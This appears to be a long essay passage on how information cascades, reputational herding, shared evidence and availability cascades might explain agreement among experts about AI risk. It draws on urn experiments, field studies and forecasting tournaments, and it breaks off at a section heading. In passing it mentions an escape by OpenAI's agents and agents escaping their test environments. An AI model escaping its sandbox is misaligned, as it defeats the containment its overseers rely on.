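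Suppose everyone initially thinks a project has a 55% chance of success, and a manager's information is right 70% of the time on average. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets bad news, which cancels the good news and returns her estimate to 55%. She invests because success is still more likely than failure, so investing is more likely to make her look able. But if success would earn the owners $1 million and failure would cost them $2 million, her decision loses them $350,000 on average. If she had gone first, the bad news would have lowered her estimate to 34% and she would have declined.

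Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this kind of herding does not generally require able managers to make the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The exception is when a manager's information gives no hint of her own ability. They also showed that reputational herding and cascades can each occur without the other. In the investment example, a manager spending her own money would not have followed her colleague, so there would have been no cascade.

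People have to judge researchers' views on AI risk before the outcome is known, so they have little to go on except what other respected researchers think. If able people usually agree, a dissenter looks less able. The resulting pressure to agree can favour either scepticism or concern. A researcher who took Bostrom's book seriously in 2014 risked looking unscientific. A sceptic may now run a similar risk at a company where most senior staff have signed a warning.

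In a cascade, Carol signs because she thinks signing is right. Someone protecting a reputation may sign without thinking so, and might answer differently in an anonymous survey. The two kinds of agreement should also respond differently to news. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour is much more stable when people face penalties for deviating, so a modest new finding could end a cascade but leave reputational agreement intact. However, if a few admired people change their minds, those who agreed only to protect their reputations have a reason to change their public position at once.

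### Vivid events and the people who publicise them

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses the case of Barbara Quimby to illustrate how most people get their beliefs about most risks from other people. Quimby lived in Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump, and wept in front of television cameras about the danger. Her fears came from her neighbours and the news, not from analysing water samples herself.

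People tend to judge how probable something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, a striking event gets people talking, the talk makes examples easier to recall, and the risk then seems larger, which produces more talk. Some people join in because they take other people's alarm as information, and others to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein point out that Americans fear waste dumps more than deer, although deer were involved in half a million car collisions in the United States in 1996 and caused a hundred deaths. They attribute the difference to how much coverage each danger receives.

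Kuran and Sunstein's process differs from the economists' cascade in two ways. The vividness of an example affects people's beliefs whether or not it is good evidence. Each new believer also makes the claim seem more credible to the next, whereas in the binary model belief stops rising after the second signature. The process is closer to Eyster and Rabin's naive inference, with social pressure added.

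Reputational pressure can also suppress concern. In one of their hypothetical cases, several residents express alarm about Love Canal and a prominent newspaper columnist calls the worry unjustified. One newcomer becomes sincerely alarmed and says so. Another is just as convinced of the danger but pretends to be calm, because the columnist could damage her career. If enough people hide their alarm as she does, the public may dismiss a grave risk.

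Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start such cascades availability entrepreneurs. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both, and their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. The organisers of the open letters about AI fit the definition, since they set out to make a risk more prominent by publicising who takes it seriously.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about extinction to distract politicians from harm their products already cause, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. Tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research on present harm, and in Kayser-Bril's account AI companies do so by pointing to future harm. Elon Musk and other executives signed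 the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the May 2023 statement on extinction and then praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

These events fit the accusation, but they don't establish a motive. An executive who sincerely wanted everyone to pause, but feared that pausing alone would only help competitors, would also have signed and carried on. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed how well the subject worked for them than to have agreed on a plan. Kayser-Bril also points out that even the nuclear industry never advertised its own potential for catastrophe. That makes the AI companies' behaviour unusual, but the nuclear industry's silence could equally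 mean that such warnings are normally bad for business.

Many people who warn also have no such interest, or act against the interest they have. Bostrom, Hawking and Russell warned in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Likelihood ratios show why this matters. Suppose an executive who profits from extinction talk would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't. That warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If an employee would give up a well-paid job to warn people with probability 0.05 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it isn't, the ratio is 5.

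The accusation is therefore a good reason to discount what executives say, but a much weaker reason to discount what others say. People who resign can still gain a large audience, though, and even a sincere person with nothing to gain may be repeating someone else's view.

### One source, many readers

Agreement can arise without anyone looking at what others do. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that when many investors buy the same fashionable shares, they may have received the same information at about the same time.

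Agreement is hard for an outsider to assess when it rests on a mixture of shared and separate evidence. Suppose five researchers sign a letter without seeing one another's decisions. Each has either run a separate test or read a report available to all five, and the tests and the report are each right 70% of the time. If all five ran separate tests, their signatures would again multiply the odds that the concern is justified by 69. If all five relied on the report, the signatures would multiply the odds by only 2.33. If each researcher was equally likely to have used either source, and the outsider cannot tell who used which, the figure is about 9.

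*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a cascade model of financial analysts who consult the same AI forecast, but the reasoning applies to any shared source. Analysts decide one at a time. Some have seen the shared forecast and the rest have independent private signals, but nobody can tell from an analyst's action which kind of evidence it was based on. The shared forecast makes runs of identical actions more common, which Wang calls echo-herding. But careful observers suspect that a run may rest on one forecast, so they give it less weight and rely on their own evidence for longer, which Wang calls the echo-discount.

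The accuracy of the shared forecast and the number of analysts who use it determine which effect dominates. When the forecast is less accurate than private signals, its users soon start following the crowd, and nobody else ever learns what the forecast was. Wrong cascades then become more common than in the standard model if more than half of the analysts use the forecast. If only a few use it, and analysts who see the options as equally good toss a coin, wrong cascades become less common because suspicious analysts keep using their private evidence.

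A very accurate forecast eventually determines the group's conclusion, no matter how many analysts have evidence of their own. If private signals are right 70% of the time and the forecast is right more than about 84.5% of the time, the group ends up wrong exactly as often as the forecast. Below that threshold, a better forecast can make the group worse. With one analyst in ten using the forecast, Wang finds two accuracy levels at which a tiny gain raises the chance of a wrong cascade by about three or four percentage points.

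Wang's echo-discount may already affect how people read the letters about AI. A sceptic who suspects that most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were reacting to the same escape by OpenAI's agents should give less weight to how many people signed. A signatory whose evidence came from elsewhere would be more persuasive if they said so.

Agreement based on shared evidence can also collapse suddenly, so from outside it can look like a cascade. If many people had independently judged the same incident report, and investigators then found that it was wrong, everyone who had relied on it would have reason to change their mind at once.

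### The reflection problem

Nearly half of the signatories on the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* were Anthropic employees. The list does not show whether they persuaded one another, signed independently after working with the same models, or were drawn to Anthropic because they were already worried.

Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem, which Manski (1993) analysed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. His later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both, even after watching many more people in front of mirrors.

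Manski distinguishes endogenous effects, where people are more likely to do something because others in their group do it, from correlated effects, where members of a group act alike because they are similar or face similar circumstances. Cascades, naive inference and reputational herding are all endogenous. Shared evidence is a correlated effect, and so is the tendency of worried people to apply to the same companies. Behaviour alone cannot separate the two types, however large the sample, so a second letter with ten thousand names would not show which type produced the agreement.

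To separate influence from shared evidence, researchers need assumptions or information beyond the pattern of agreement itself. Manski found in 1993 that researchers can infer nothing about group influence unless they already know each person's reference group, meaning the people whose behaviour might affect that person. For an engineer at Anthropic, that might be a team of eight, the whole company, or a few researchers elsewhere whom the engineer follows online. Even with that information, what researchers can infer depends on how closely group membership is related to the other things that affect behaviour. If the engineers who sit together also test the same model, influence and shared evidence remain hard to separate.

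Manski argues that incomplete evidence can still narrow the range of possible answers, but that claiming a narrower range requires stronger assumptions. For AI risk, this suggests asking how much of the agreement could be copying, given what is known about who saw what and when, instead of looking for proof that all or none of it is.

### What to look for under each process

The four distinguishing features of a cascade are fragility, dependence on public signals, the decisive influence of early endorsements, and differences between private and public opinion. The last requires careful interpretation, because people in a strict cascade sincerely endorse the statements they sign, and their private opinions differ only in the probabilities they would give confidentially.

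None of the signatures is unique to cascades. Opinion can also reverse suddenly when a source is discredited, and people respond to public signals under almost every process. Naive inference gives early speakers even more weight than a cascade does. The probabilities people give confidentially also vary in herds where no cascade ever starts. The table includes convergent evidence for comparison.

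| Process | Fragility | Dependence on public signals | Order and timing | Private and public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | High, however long the run | High: after the first few people, only earlier actions matter | A few early movers decide the outcome | Sincere endorsements, but varied confidential probabilities |
| Herd with no limit on private evidence | Falls as the run grows, but one informed refusal can end it | High, except for people with very strong evidence | Early movers matter, but later people correct errors | Sincere endorsements, but varied confidential probabilities |
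| Accurate probabilities, stated openly and read carefully | Falls as evidence accumulates | Moderate: each figure combines public and private evidence | Order has little lasting effect | Little difference |
| Naive inference | Low, because confidence keeps growing | High: each repetition counts as new evidence | Early movers have far too much weight | Little difference |
| Reputational herding | Low when new evidence appears, high when respected people change sides | High: people watch those whose approval matters | Followers wait for high-status people | Possibly large |
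| Availability cascade | High where people know little, lower where they fear disapproval | High: vivid events and news coverage matter most | Waves of concern after a striking event | Some difference, where people fear disapproval |
| Shared evidence | High if the source is discredited, otherwise low | High: opinion follows the shared source | A burst after publication, in no particular order | Little difference |
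| Convergent evidence | Low | Low | Follows the dates of people's separate observations | Little difference |

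## What experiments and field studies show about detecting cascades

Because of the reflection problem, observing that people agree is not enough to tell whether they copied one another or responded to the same evidence. In laboratory experiments, researchers have distinguished the two by giving participants their private evidence, so they could see who acted against it. In field studies, they have mostly relied on differences in what people could see of one another's choices.

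### Known private evidence

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first experiment to document information cascades. Six people took turns at the urn game that Baltag and colleagues later analysed. Each privately drew a ball that indicated the correct urn two times in three, then publicly guessed which urn it was. This design removes most rival explanations for agreement. The draws are separate, so participants share no evidence, and nobody earns anything by agreeing. The experimenters also knew the colour of every ball, so they could count how often people guessed against their own draw.

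*Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, compares 45 of these sequences with much longer ones from its own experiments. In 64% of the 45, a cascade formed and lasted to the end, and in another 27% one formed and then broke. People went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it. They also did so nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it, which looks like error.

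These departures make a long run more informative than in the standard model, where every choice inside a cascade has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose the two rates are 25% and 5%. If the cascade is correct, two thirds of people hold a ball that agrees with it, and about 88% of all people will follow it. If it is wrong, only one third hold such a ball, and about 82% will follow. Each extra follower therefore multiplies the odds that the cascade is correct by about 1.08. Twenty more followers multiply those odds by almost 5, and one dissenter divides them by about 1.6.

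Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 guesses with students at Caltech and UCLA. According to the standard theory, nearly every sequence should have settled into one permanent cascade, but only 25 did. In the others, cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed. Depending on the version of the experiment, sequences averaged three to eight cascades, which lasted an average of two to eight guesses.

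In 84% of the collapses, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. More than three quarters of the guesses made immediately afterwards matched the guesser's own ball, so guesses were again revealing private evidence. After an incorrect cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, whereas after a correct cascade broke, the next was incorrect less than 6% of the time. Most broken cascades re-formed on the same side, but over a long sequence the groups moved towards the right answer.

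Cascades were much more stable when the balls were more accurate. With balls that were right five times in nine, only 5 of 172 sequences contained a cascade that formed and never broke. With balls that were right six times in nine, 20 of 150 did, and in a single extra session with balls that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 did. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes are costly. The probability that someone guesses urn A is

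1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π))),

where π is the probability that she gives to urn A after seeing her ball and the earlier guesses, and λ measures how closely her choices follow her beliefs. If λ is zero she guesses at random, and as λ grows the model approaches the standard one. Suppose the first two people both guess A, each following their own ball, and the third draws a ball for B. If balls are right three times in four, she should still be 75% sure of A, so guessing B would be an expensive mistake. If they are right five times in nine, she should be only 56% sure, and guessing B costs her little. Where private evidence is weak, as it probably is for most people who worry about AI, a cascade should therefore waver a good deal.

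These findings all required a record of the balls people drew. Goeree and colleagues show that an outsider who sees only the guesses can rule out almost nothing. Suppose three people guess A and the fourth guesses B. Perhaps the first drew a ball for A, the next two copied that guess regardless of what they drew, and the fourth drew a ball for B, which cancelled the first person's ball and left a tie to break. As long as people may break ties either way, an explanation of this kind fits any sequence of guesses. An outsider who sees only the signatures on an open letter has the same problem.

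### Asking what would change someone's mind

When someone's own evidence agrees with the crowd, her choice doesn't show whether she followed the crowd, because she would have made the same choice alone. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, avoided this problem by asking people how they would respond to their evidence before they saw it. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) describe the method in detail in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*. Eight people each receive a random number between −10 and 10 and must predict whether the eight numbers add up to more or less than zero. Before seeing her number, each person chooses a cut-off. If the number is above the cut-off, the computer records the prediction "positive", and otherwise "negative".

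A participant with a cut-off of −10 will predict "positive" whatever her number is, so she is in a cascade. A participant with a cut-off of −8 will very probably join the herd but would leave it if her number were −9. Their recorded predictions would nearly always be the same, but their cut-offs show which of them was still willing to use her own evidence.

The difference matters because this game produces herds without cascades even among people who reason perfectly. Suppose they can see all the earlier predictions. The first person has no reason to favour either side and chooses a cut-off of 0. If she predicts "positive", her number was between 0 and 10, or 5 on average, so the second person needs a number above only −5 to make the same prediction. If he does, his number averages 2.5, and the third person's cut-off is −7.5. Each further "positive" halves the cut-off's distance from −10,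 so it never quite gets there. After seven in a row, the eighth person's cut-off is about −9.92, and the chance that she breaks the run is 0.4%. This is a limit cascade, in which every choice still depends slightly on private evidence, but an observer who couldn't see the cut-offs would almost certainly mistake it for a true cascade.

In one of two experiments with students in Strasbourg, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008, *Fragility of Information Cascades*) asked participants to state their beliefs as a probability at every step. Participants earned most, on average, by answering honestly. They grew more confident with every further matching choice, unlike people in the standard model. They may have been making the error that Eyster and Rabin described, or they may have realised that some of the people ahead of them were relying on the balls they had drawn.

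Koessler and colleagues also tested how easily cascades break. A second line of participants saw the same choices, but the balls they drew indicated the correct answer four times in five instead of two times in three. That was accurate enough that they should always have followed their own ball, even against a cascade, but they did so in less than 35% of the 107 cases where the two conflicted.

This result and the constant breaking of cascades that Goeree and colleagues saw can both hold, because a long run gives many people the chance to dissent, even if each is reluctant. If each person with strong contrary evidence has a 35% chance of acting on it, the chance that five such people all stay silent is about 12%. This reluctance also means that agreement in public opinion may still be copied even if it survives a piece of contrary news.

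Participants in urn experiments see what others do, but most people learn about AI risk from what others say. Çelen and colleagues compared the two. In some sessions, each participant saw the previous person's choice. In others, the previous person recommended an option and earned a dollar if the participant chose correctly. A perfect reasoner would learn the same thing from a recommendation as from a choice, but participants were far more willing to follow the recommendation, and they earned more as a result. Experiments in which participants only see each other's choices may therefore understate how far people follow an explicit warning, although the advisers in this experiment had a strong incentive to be honest and no competing interest.

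### How readily people follow

People in herding experiments usually copy others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments, enough to work out which choice paid best in each situation. When it paid to follow others and contradict their own signal, people chose wrongly more often than not and earned only 53% of what they could have. The average person switched only when the odds that her own signal was wrong exceeded two to one, although she would have been right most often by switching at anything better than even odds.

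Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, had already found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than perfect reasoning did. Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title as Weizsäcker's paper, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy, although the experimenters had told everyone the true figures. According to Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, they later used more data and a modified method and found that people still favored their own signals, but less strongly than Weizsäcker had reported.

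Stubbornness of this kind delays cascades and makes the resulting runs stronger evidence. Suppose each researcher's test is right 60% of the time and everybody follows their own test until the odds against it pass two to one. Each of the first three signatures then reveals an alarming test, and the fourth person is the first who would ignore a reassuring one. A run of three or more signatures has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, twice the 1.71 in the standard model. Applying the standard model's discount to a long list of names would therefore understate the evidence somewhat.

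Most cascade experiments let each person choose once. Agranov and colleagues ran one closer to ordinary life, in which 606 participants kept learning and could change their minds. In the main version, groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn twenty times. After every round, each member received a new ball whose colour matched the urn's 60% of the time. In one set of groups, everybody could see all the balls. In another, they could also see everyone's past guesses, which added no information about the urn.

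Perfect reasoners would have ignored the guesses, but participants used them, which raised accuracy by about 5% and the average size of the majority by about 10%. The guesses helped because people make mistakes when counting balls. When the colours were nearly balanced, participants chose the better-supported colour 73% of the time if they saw only balls and 79% if they also saw guesses. When the balls clearly favoured one colour, participants paid little attention to others' guesses. Those who did well on a short intelligence test relied on others' guesses slightly more than the rest did, so copying in this game was not a sign of low ability.

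The members of this group had only shared evidence, yet copying still produced part of their agreement and improved it. Shared evidence and copying can therefore work together, though they are usually treated as competing explanations. People may copy precisely because the shared evidence is hard to interpret, and the arguments about AI risk are harder to weigh than a tally of red and green balls.

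Agranov and colleagues also ran groups whose members could see one another's guesses but not one another's balls. These participants did better than people working alone but worse than those who could see all the balls. Groups of eight learned no faster than groups of four when members saw only guesses, but when they saw both balls and guesses, the larger groups were right about 10% more often.

Copying can also leave people worse off. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people chose at the same time in each period after seeing what earlier groups had chosen. All four had reacted to the same history, so a careful observer would sometimes have had to go against the crowd to avoid counting that history four times. Hardly anyone did, and participants would have earned much more by ignoring everyone else.

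### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In field studies, researchers don't know what private evidence people hold. Romano makes this point about traders in *Informational cascades in financial economics*. Their reasons for herding are hard to separate without data on their private beliefs. Researchers have looked for situations where they can isolate the effect of seeing other people's choices.

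The simplest way to detect a cascade is to set up a situation where there is nothing to learn. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which Stanley Milgram's assistants stood staring up at nothing, and crowds of passers-by stopped to stare as well. Since there was nothing to see, the passers-by must have been responding to the people already staring. In field experiments on hiring, researchers vary the social information by sending employers applications that differ in how long the applicant has been out of work. Employers treat a long gap as a sign that other firms have turned the person down. In another field experiment, even professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

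*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) came closest to rerunning history. It used a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided this second group among several separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every world had the same songs, so if a song became a hit in one and failed in another, its quality could not be the reason.

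Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would be hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world would have seen a clear winner and could easily have attributed its success to its quality.

The experiment shows that visitors influenced one another, but it doesn't establish a cascade in the strict sense. In the cascade model, a visitor tries a popular song because its popularity suggests that it is good. A visitor might also try it because friends may be talking about it or because the number catches the eye, and the model covers neither of these reasons.

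In *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009) studied a market they could not control. They found that downloads of a program jumped or dropped when its popularity ranking changed. A program doesn't improve when it moves up the ranking, so a sudden jump suggests that the ranking caused it. User reviews made no difference to downloads of the most popular program but mattered more the lower a program ranked, as one would expect if people had stopped consulting other information about the leader. However, programs near the top of a list are also easier to find, which would produce a jump even if nobody inferred anything about quality.

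American hospitals offer a donated kidney to patients in order of their place in a queue, so anyone who receives a late offer knows that others have refused it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that patients turn down good kidneys for this reason. Because bad kidneys are also refused many times, Zhang (2010), in *The Sound of Silence*, built a statistical model of each patient's decision to separate the effect of earlier refusals from that of the kidney's quality. In simulations with this model, patients made better use of the kidneys when they knew why earlier patients had refused, since a kidney that was a poor match for one patient may still suit the next. This conclusion depends on the model being right, because the study had no experiment.

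Unlike songs and software, loans have a clear outcome against which to check the crowd's judgment, because the borrower eventually repays or defaults. Yao, Lin and Wu (2025) used bids on loans to study the wisdom of crowds and concluded, as their title puts it, that "Bids Predict Loan Quality". Loan outcomes show whether the lenders' agreement contained information, which is often what an outsider most wants to know, but not how the lenders came to agree.

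### What could carry over to AI risk

Each of these studies depended on at least one thing that ordinary opinion data lack.

| What the researchers had | Where they had it | What it let them separate | Available for AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of private evidence | Urn experiments | Copying from acting on one's own evidence | Partly, inside AI companies |
| Choices stated in advance for every possible signal | Cut-off experiments | Cascades from other herds | Roughly, through surveys |
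| Parallel worlds | Music market | Chance and influence from quality | No |
| Control over who saw others' choices | Music market, repeated urn game | Influence from shared evidence | Yes, for new messages |
| A later outcome | Loans, urns | Accurate agreement from mistaken agreement | Only for short-term forecasts |

AI companies could run the studies closest to the urn experiments, because they know which employees have tested which unreleased models and who has read which incident report. A company could ask its staff for probability estimates before and after circulating a report, and compare people who had seen the evidence first-hand with people who had only heard about it from colleagues. The evidence would still be harder to interpret than a coloured ball, since two engineers can watch the same model misbehave and disagree about what it means.

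A version of the cut-off method can be used without inside access. Before the results of a planned safety test come out, a pollster could ask researchers which result would lead them to withdraw their support for a letter. Someone who names a plausible result is still open to evidence, like the participant who set a cut-off of −8. Someone who can't name one might be in a cascade or might already have strong evidence. Çelen and Kariv could rule out the second possibility because they had set the range of the numbers themselves, but the pollster would also have to ask what each person based their view on. The answers would be hypothetical, and respondents would lose no money by answering carelessly.

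There is only one history of opinion about AI. Countries or research fields that have little contact are poor substitutes for parallel worlds, because they differ in many other ways and the people in them increasingly read the same papers and hear the same warnings.

Exposure is the easiest thing to vary. The organisers of the next open letter could show the text to everyone they invite, but the existing signatures to only a random half. If far more people signed after seeing the names, the difference would measure the influence of the names, because both halves would on average hold the same evidence. Pollsters can likewise tell some respondents what experts think, but not others. The persuasion studies on AI risk vary exposure to arguments and warnings in much the same way.

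Such experiments can't control everything that participants know about one another's views. Salganik and colleagues could do so in the music market because visitors had never heard the songs, but by 2026 hardly any AI researcher is new to the debate. Someone in the half that sees no names may have known for years what Hinton thinks, so the comparison measures only the effect of one more exposure. A small difference could mean that copying never mattered much, or that it had already happened before the experiment. Even a large difference would not show whether the signatories were learning from the names, protecting their reputations or seeking safety in numbers. Letting half of each group sign anonymously would help to isolate the effect of reputation.

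Predictions of extinction cannot yet be checked against an outcome, and confirmation would come too late to be useful. But the people who make them also make forecasts that can be scored, such as what models will be able to do next year or how often agents will escape their test environments. Researchers could record each person's forecasts before and after showing them their colleagues' forecasts, then check which were more accurate. This would show whether the community becomes more or less accurate when its members follow one another, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

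## Fragility to small shocks

A cascade can include thousands of people and still rest on the evidence of the first two, so one modest piece of contrary news can stop it. Agreement based on thousands of separate observations should barely change in response to the same news. Comparing opinion data from before and after the news can therefore help distinguish a cascade from convergent evidence, even if nobody knows what private evidence people hold.

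### How one signal breaks a cascade

Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal, of the same quality as each person's private signal, could make the next person's action depend on their own signal again.

In the example of the researchers' letter, suppose that tests are right 70% of the time and that a hundred researchers have signed in a row. Their signatures multiply the odds of danger by only 3.05. Someone then publishes a reassuring test, whose likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, cuts the combined figure to 1.31. Starting from even odds, the next researcher now puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 57% instead of 75%. Her own test would raise her estimate to 75% if alarming and lower it to 36% if reassuring, so she signs only if it is alarming.

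If ten researchers had signed without seeing one another's decisions, the same published test would barely change the probability of danger. The combined ratio would fall from about 4,780 to 2,050, and the probability from 99.98% to 99.95%.

| Signatures | Combined ratio | After one contrary public test | Contrary tests needed before the next person might decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of any length | 3.05 | 1.31 | 1 |
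| Five independent | 69 | 30 | 4 |
| Ten independent | 4,780 | 2,050 | 9 |

The published test can be even weaker than a private one and still break the cascade. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that it only has to offset the last signature before the cascade began, "even if millions subsequently imitated". In this example, a test that is right slightly more than 57% of the time would be enough.

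A broken cascade may restart rather than reverse. If the next researcher's test is alarming, she signs, the combined ratio returns to 3.05, and the cascade resumes. A run of refusals starts only once reassuring results outnumber alarming ones by two. After one contrary public test, the group returns to signing in about two thirds of cases.

A cascade can also break because people suspect that the facts have changed. In an example from the 1992 paper, after a hundred people have acted, there is a 10% chance that the truth is drawn again at random, and so a 5% chance that the right answer changes. If private signals are right 90% of the time, the next person goes back to following their own. The group then reverses itself with a probability of at least 9.35%, almost twice the probability that the right answer has changed. If signals are right only 70% of the time, the same 10% chance of a new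 draw isn't enough to break the cascade, because someone with a reassuring test would still put the chance of danger at 53% and sign. The chance of a new draw would have to exceed 21%. AI systems change so quickly that people may often suspect a change with that much confidence.

Fragility is useful because it lets a group escape a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private signals are right 75% of the time and no public signals arrive, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of ten public signals per thousand people raises that to 98%. A field with as much news as AI should therefore not stay in a mistaken cascade for long, provided the news is accurate and people don't all learn it from one faulty source.

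### What surviving a shock can show

If concern about AI rested on strong convergent evidence, it would almost certainly survive a piece of reassuring news. In the example above, a cascade would recover from such news about two thirds of the time. Survival is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable under convergent evidence as under a cascade. If concern survived four such shocks, the ratio would be about 5, which is useful evidence but much weaker than the contrast between 1.31 and 2,050 might suggest.

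Only news that AI is less risky than people thought can provide this test. A rise in concern after an AI model misbehaves fits convergent evidence, shared evidence and an availability cascade equally well. The news must also be modest, since strong enough evidence should change anyone's mind, and someone must ask the same question before and after the news. An open letter is little use here because its list of names normally only grows.

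Agreement can also withstand contrary evidence for bad reasons. In Eyster and Rabin's model of naive inference, someone who sees ten signatures in a cascade counts them as ten separate tests. She reaches the same ratio of 4,780 as someone with ten real observations, and her mind is just as hard to change. Agreement that rests on social pressure is also hard to change. If concern about AI survives contrary news, that counts against a simple cascade, but it doesn't show that the concern is well founded.

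### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people who disagreed about existential risks to change one another's minds. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. According to a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written arguments in teams. The institute offered prizes for good arguments. Because no one could check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

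| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

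Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, adds that this was true even of the most active participants.

This is some evidence against a cascade among the AI experts who took part. If their concern had rested on a few early opinions, and they had understood that, learning that dozens of careful forecasters disagreed should have changed their minds considerably. Participants also stated probabilities, so even a small change of mind would have been visible.

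However, people with good evidence should have been able to persuade others with it, and the experts mostly failed to do so. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially on long-term questions, where they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term. Someone who relies on a consensus and overestimates its size would be hard to persuade for the same reason as Eyster and Rabin's naive observer.

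The tournament may also have attracted people who were unusually hard to persuade. In comments on the announcement, readers noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long promoted work on AI risk. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded.

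*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project that gave people more time with one another's arguments. The institute recruited 22 people in two groups, a concerned group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and the two groups still disagreed afterwards.

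The sceptics then faced a shock from the speed of AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated this progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

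These results should make superforecasters expect faster progress, but they are weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. The experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters across all 38 questions, and both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried people were about the long term.

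### Forecasts in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but asked people to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 assuming slow progress, and 10% assuming rapid progress.

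Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without any such assumption. The 2022 experts were different people, so the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried. But they give no sign that expert estimates of catastrophe rose along with public alarm in the intervening years.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. The superforecasters evidently accept that AI can do serious harm. Part of the disagreement over larger catastrophes was about whether early disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

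The panel can also show whether the same people change their minds, which a comparison with 2022 cannot. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Some of these experts changed their views about AI, although the question concerned its importance, not its danger.

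### An evening at Harvard

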